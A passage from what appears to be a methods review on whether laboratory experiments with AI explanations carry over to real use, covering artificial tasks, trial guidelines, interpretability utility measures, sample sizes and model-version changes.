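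The method also allows prediction tasks. An auditor may need to know what a model will do next, and in that case the decision the auditor has to make is itself a prediction of the model's behavior.

### The case for artificial tasks

Mook (1983), in *In Defense of External Invalidity*, answered critics who dismissed psychology experiments as unlike real life. He argued that many experimenters never meant to generalise from the laboratory. Some want to know whether something can happen at all, even if it rarely does. Others want to test a theory's prediction about what people will do in the laboratory. An artificial setting can strengthen a result, for example when an effect appears under conditions that ought to prevent it.

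Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, goes further and argues that a more lifelike test can be a worse one, because a good test is one where competing theories predict different results. Suppose a freeway is wet, and either it rained or someone washed the road. Wet streets in a nearby town would closely resemble the wet freeway, but someone could have washed those too. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree look nothing like a freeway, but they are much better evidence of rain because washing the road is unlikely to wet them.

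Baer and colleagues chose artificial curves because a more realistic task could have hidden the effect of a more accurate heat map. Most earlier experiments on the accuracy of explanations had used pictures, and people can often recognise what is in a picture whatever the heat map shows. In one such experiment that they cite, participants often succeeded even when the heat map marked the wrong place.

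### Which claims have to carry over

The two sides mostly defend different claims. Chow contrasts theory-testing with what he calls the agricultural model of experimentation. A farmer who tests a fertiliser wants to use it afterwards, so it matters whether the soil and seeds in the experiment resemble the farm's. In the theory-testing example, no one plans to use the leaves on the tree afterwards.

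| Claim | Does the laboratory result have to carry over? |
|---|---|
| Seeing how a model works always helps people catch its mistakes | No. The apartment experiments are a counterexample, however artificial |
| People can call highlights helpful and still choose worse with them | No. The document-matching experiment shows that it can happen |
| People who control a generative model's dials well know what the dials do | Not to a workplace, but the task has to measure understanding |
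| This explanation will help fraud analysts lose less money | Yes, to those analysts, their orders and their model |

Developers of a new explanation method usually test the same heat map or list of features that they want people to use. If they claim it will help users, the laboratory result must carry over to real use, and Mook's defence of artificial experiments doesn't cover that claim. The defence does cover experiments on why explanations succeed or fail, such as tests of whether people skip them when they can.

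A failed experiment counts against a theory only if the theory implies success in that task. If a theory holds that explanations help doctors by reminding them of things they learned in training, a failure with crowdworkers, who lack that training, is little evidence against it. An experiment can also show that an effect is possible without showing how common it is. For example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented their three-bathroom apartment, and buyers seldom see one like it.

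*Great Results in the Psych Lab*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Mitchell's comparison of psychology results from the laboratory and the field. Of 217 field results, 30 went in the opposite direction to the laboratory results. Agreement was best in work and organisational psychology and poorer in social psychology. Mitchell concluded that researchers have to judge transfer "finding by finding, setting by setting". These figures can't be applied to explanations, but they are a good reason to distrust any claim that laboratory results always transfer or never do.

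### Saying in advance what a result covers

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to an AI affects people. They apply equally well to trials of explanations. Researchers should define the people they want to draw conclusions about, including their expertise and familiarity with AI, and describe the task, setting and exact AI version. They should also tell readers where not to apply the result.

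The guidelines include a sentence template for reporting a finding, and a claim that doesn't fit it probably goes beyond the data. For the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the sentence would read roughly: "Among hospital clinicians judging written cases with a biased AI, heat maps changed accuracy by about +2 points (plausible range −2.7 to +7.2), compared with the same AI without heat maps, over three cases each." Claims about real patients, other kinds of bias or months of use would need more evidence.

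Researchers should also write down beforehand how they expect the AI to help and how it might fail. For the circuit boards, they might expect workers to look at the spot the heat map highlights, compare it with the reference picture, and reject the board if the two differ. Recordings or think-aloud sessions can show which step fails. Knowing the steps also helps others judge whether the result will carry over, because a factory without a reference picture could see that the second step would fail there.

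### Comparing with the model alone

Under the guidelines, researchers should justify their choice of control group. The options listed include people with no tool, people with a placebo and people following standard practice. A study testing a claim about an explanation needs a control group that uses the same model on the same screen without the explanation.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, build this comparison into a protocol for mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. It has four tasks for people:

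- *Prediction:* use an explanation of part of the model to predict its behaviour on new inputs.
- *Identification:* find the cause of an error in the model's output.
- *Intervention:* propose a fix, which the researchers then try.
- *Agreement:* write an explanation independently of other people, so that researchers can see whether the explanations match.

Two of the proposed measures subtract what people achieve without help:

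explanation utility = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

debugging utility = share of errors fixed with the explanation − share without it

If engineers fix 18 of 40 errors with an explanation and 12 of 40 without one, the debugging utility is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. Fixing errors is an engineer's real job, so this measure is much closer to real use than prediction is. Agreement is the weakest evidence of usefulness among the four measures, because people can all misread a model in the same way.

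Barez and colleagues caution that studies with people are slow, expensive and subjective, and that their results depend on the task. Differences in expertise are another problem, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a doctor, and vice versa.

### Changing one thing at a time

The two fraud experiments differed in so many ways that nobody could tell which difference had changed the results. A 2011 paper on experiments in human-computer interaction, *Of Course I Wouldn't Do That in Real Life*, separates realism into appearance, content, task and setting. A researcher can make one of these more realistic and hold the others constant.

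The paper also warns that a lack of realism can distort the comparison inside the laboratory. For instance, if participants doubt that an invented AI is real, an explanation might make the AI seem more real. The researcher could then mistake the effect of a more believable AI for the effect of useful information.

For transfer, the important question is whether the explanation's benefit changes, which is different from whether scores change. Here is an invented example:

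| Condition | Without explanation | With explanation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratory task | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| Same task under time pressure | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| Same task with feedback on mistakes | 72% | 73% | 1 point |

Time pressure lowers everyone's accuracy, but the benefit of the explanation carries over. With feedback, accuracy stays about the same or falls slightly, but most of the benefit disappears, perhaps because people learn to ignore the explanation.

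Researchers can't test every feature of a workplace, so they have to choose which ones to test. *External Validity Is More Than Skin Deep* (1982) argues that transfer depends on the meaning participants give to the task rather than on how lifelike it looks. By this reasoning, a realistic hospital screen matters less than whether a doctor treats the AI's output as a colleague's advice or as the subject of a test.

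Testing whether a benefit differs between two settings takes many participants. The trial guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when nothing better is known, and using a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims instead of the usual 0.05. By a standard calculation, an experiment with two separate groups then needs about 330 to 590 people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. To compare the benefit between two settings, the guidelines suggest allowing for about four times as many, or 1,300 to 2,400. The researcher is then comparing two differences, each measured on half the participants. This doubles the margin of error, and halving it again takes four times as many people.

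Crowdsourced experiments can recruit that many participants, but few employers could supply so many fraud analysts or job counsellors. Having each professional work under every condition reduces the number needed, but it doesn't make a handful of people at one company more representative of their profession.

### Cheap tests before expensive ones

Because trials with professionals are so costly, researchers need to discard weak ideas earlier. Hullman recommends checking the potential gain before testing an explanation on anyone. Combined with the pilots and think-aloud sessions in the trial guidelines and the cheaper tests already described, this suggests the following order:

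1. Use past cases to calculate the potential gain. If it is small, choose another decision.
2. Have some of the intended users decide without an explanation, and calculate how much of the gain remains.
3. Compare several explanations with trained stand-ins or prediction tasks, and drop the worst.
4. Watch a few people think aloud with the explanations that are left, and fix what confuses them.
5. Run a randomised experiment with the intended users, including a group that sees the model without an explanation.
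6. Compare the measured benefit with the gain that was available.

The third step is the riskiest, because a screening test can eliminate the explanation that would have worked best. Screening is safe only if it ranks explanations roughly as the full test does, and the evidence so far isn't encouraging. Baer and colleagues describe three studies that compared computed scores with people's performance on images. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between the scores and how well people classified images with an AI's help. Colin and colleagues found no clear link with how well people predicted the model, and on some data people did worse with explanations that scored higher. Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of heat map using computed scores, people's ratings and people's performance, and found that which kind was best depended on the measure. But the explanations in these studies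 also differed in appearance and complexity, and their scores often differed only slightly, so the studies could have missed a weak relationship.

Properly checking whether a simple test predicts the results of a more realistic one takes more explanations than most studies include. Suppose a prediction task ranks five explanations A, B, C, D, E, and a decision experiment ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The rank correlation is 0.8, but 8 of the 120 possible orders agree at least that well, so a test that ranked the explanations at random would do so about 7% of the time. With three explanations, even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six.

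Researchers could build a larger comparison by pooling studies if each one reported both kinds of result. The protocol from Barez and colleagues would help because it includes tests with people as well as four kinds of evidence that don't need human participants, such as whether a finding is stable and whether the identified parts of a model cause its behaviour. With enough studies, researchers could see which of the four kinds of evidence predict how much people benefit.

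### When the model changes before the trial ends

Trials also take time. In the job-centre trial by Wan and colleagues, more than two years passed between the first cases and the collection of clients' outcomes. A company may replace a language model several times in that time. The trial guidelines cite interviews with 16 people who had run trials of AI. They described the same difficulty, and also said that participants' familiarity with AI kept changing and that control groups could use AI outside the study.

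The guidelines recommend using one fixed version of the model throughout a trial and recording its settings and instructions. This makes the result interpretable, but the result may describe a model that nobody uses any more, and the guidelines acknowledge that this problem remains. They also say that some teams will struggle to meet all 33 requirements, and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

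Findings about people should last longer than measurements of a particular model. A figure for how much GPT-4's explanations helped people predict GPT-4 may not apply to its successors. But if a study finds that people skip explanations that take effort to read, a new model would change that finding only by changing the effort or the reward. This is a practical reason to test theories, as Mook and Chow advocate. Chow would have researchers work out what the theory implies for the new situation and test that, instead of repeating the old experiment. Here, they would test whether the new model's explanations help more when they take less effort to check.

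When a result depends on the model version, researchers could repeat the cheap tests on each new model and run another trial only if the test results change. But they would have checked how those tests relate to people's decisions only with the old model. A new model's explanations might make its behavior easier to predict and also be more persuasive when it is wrong. A small decision experiment with each major version, using cases where the model is known to be wrong, would be a sensible check.
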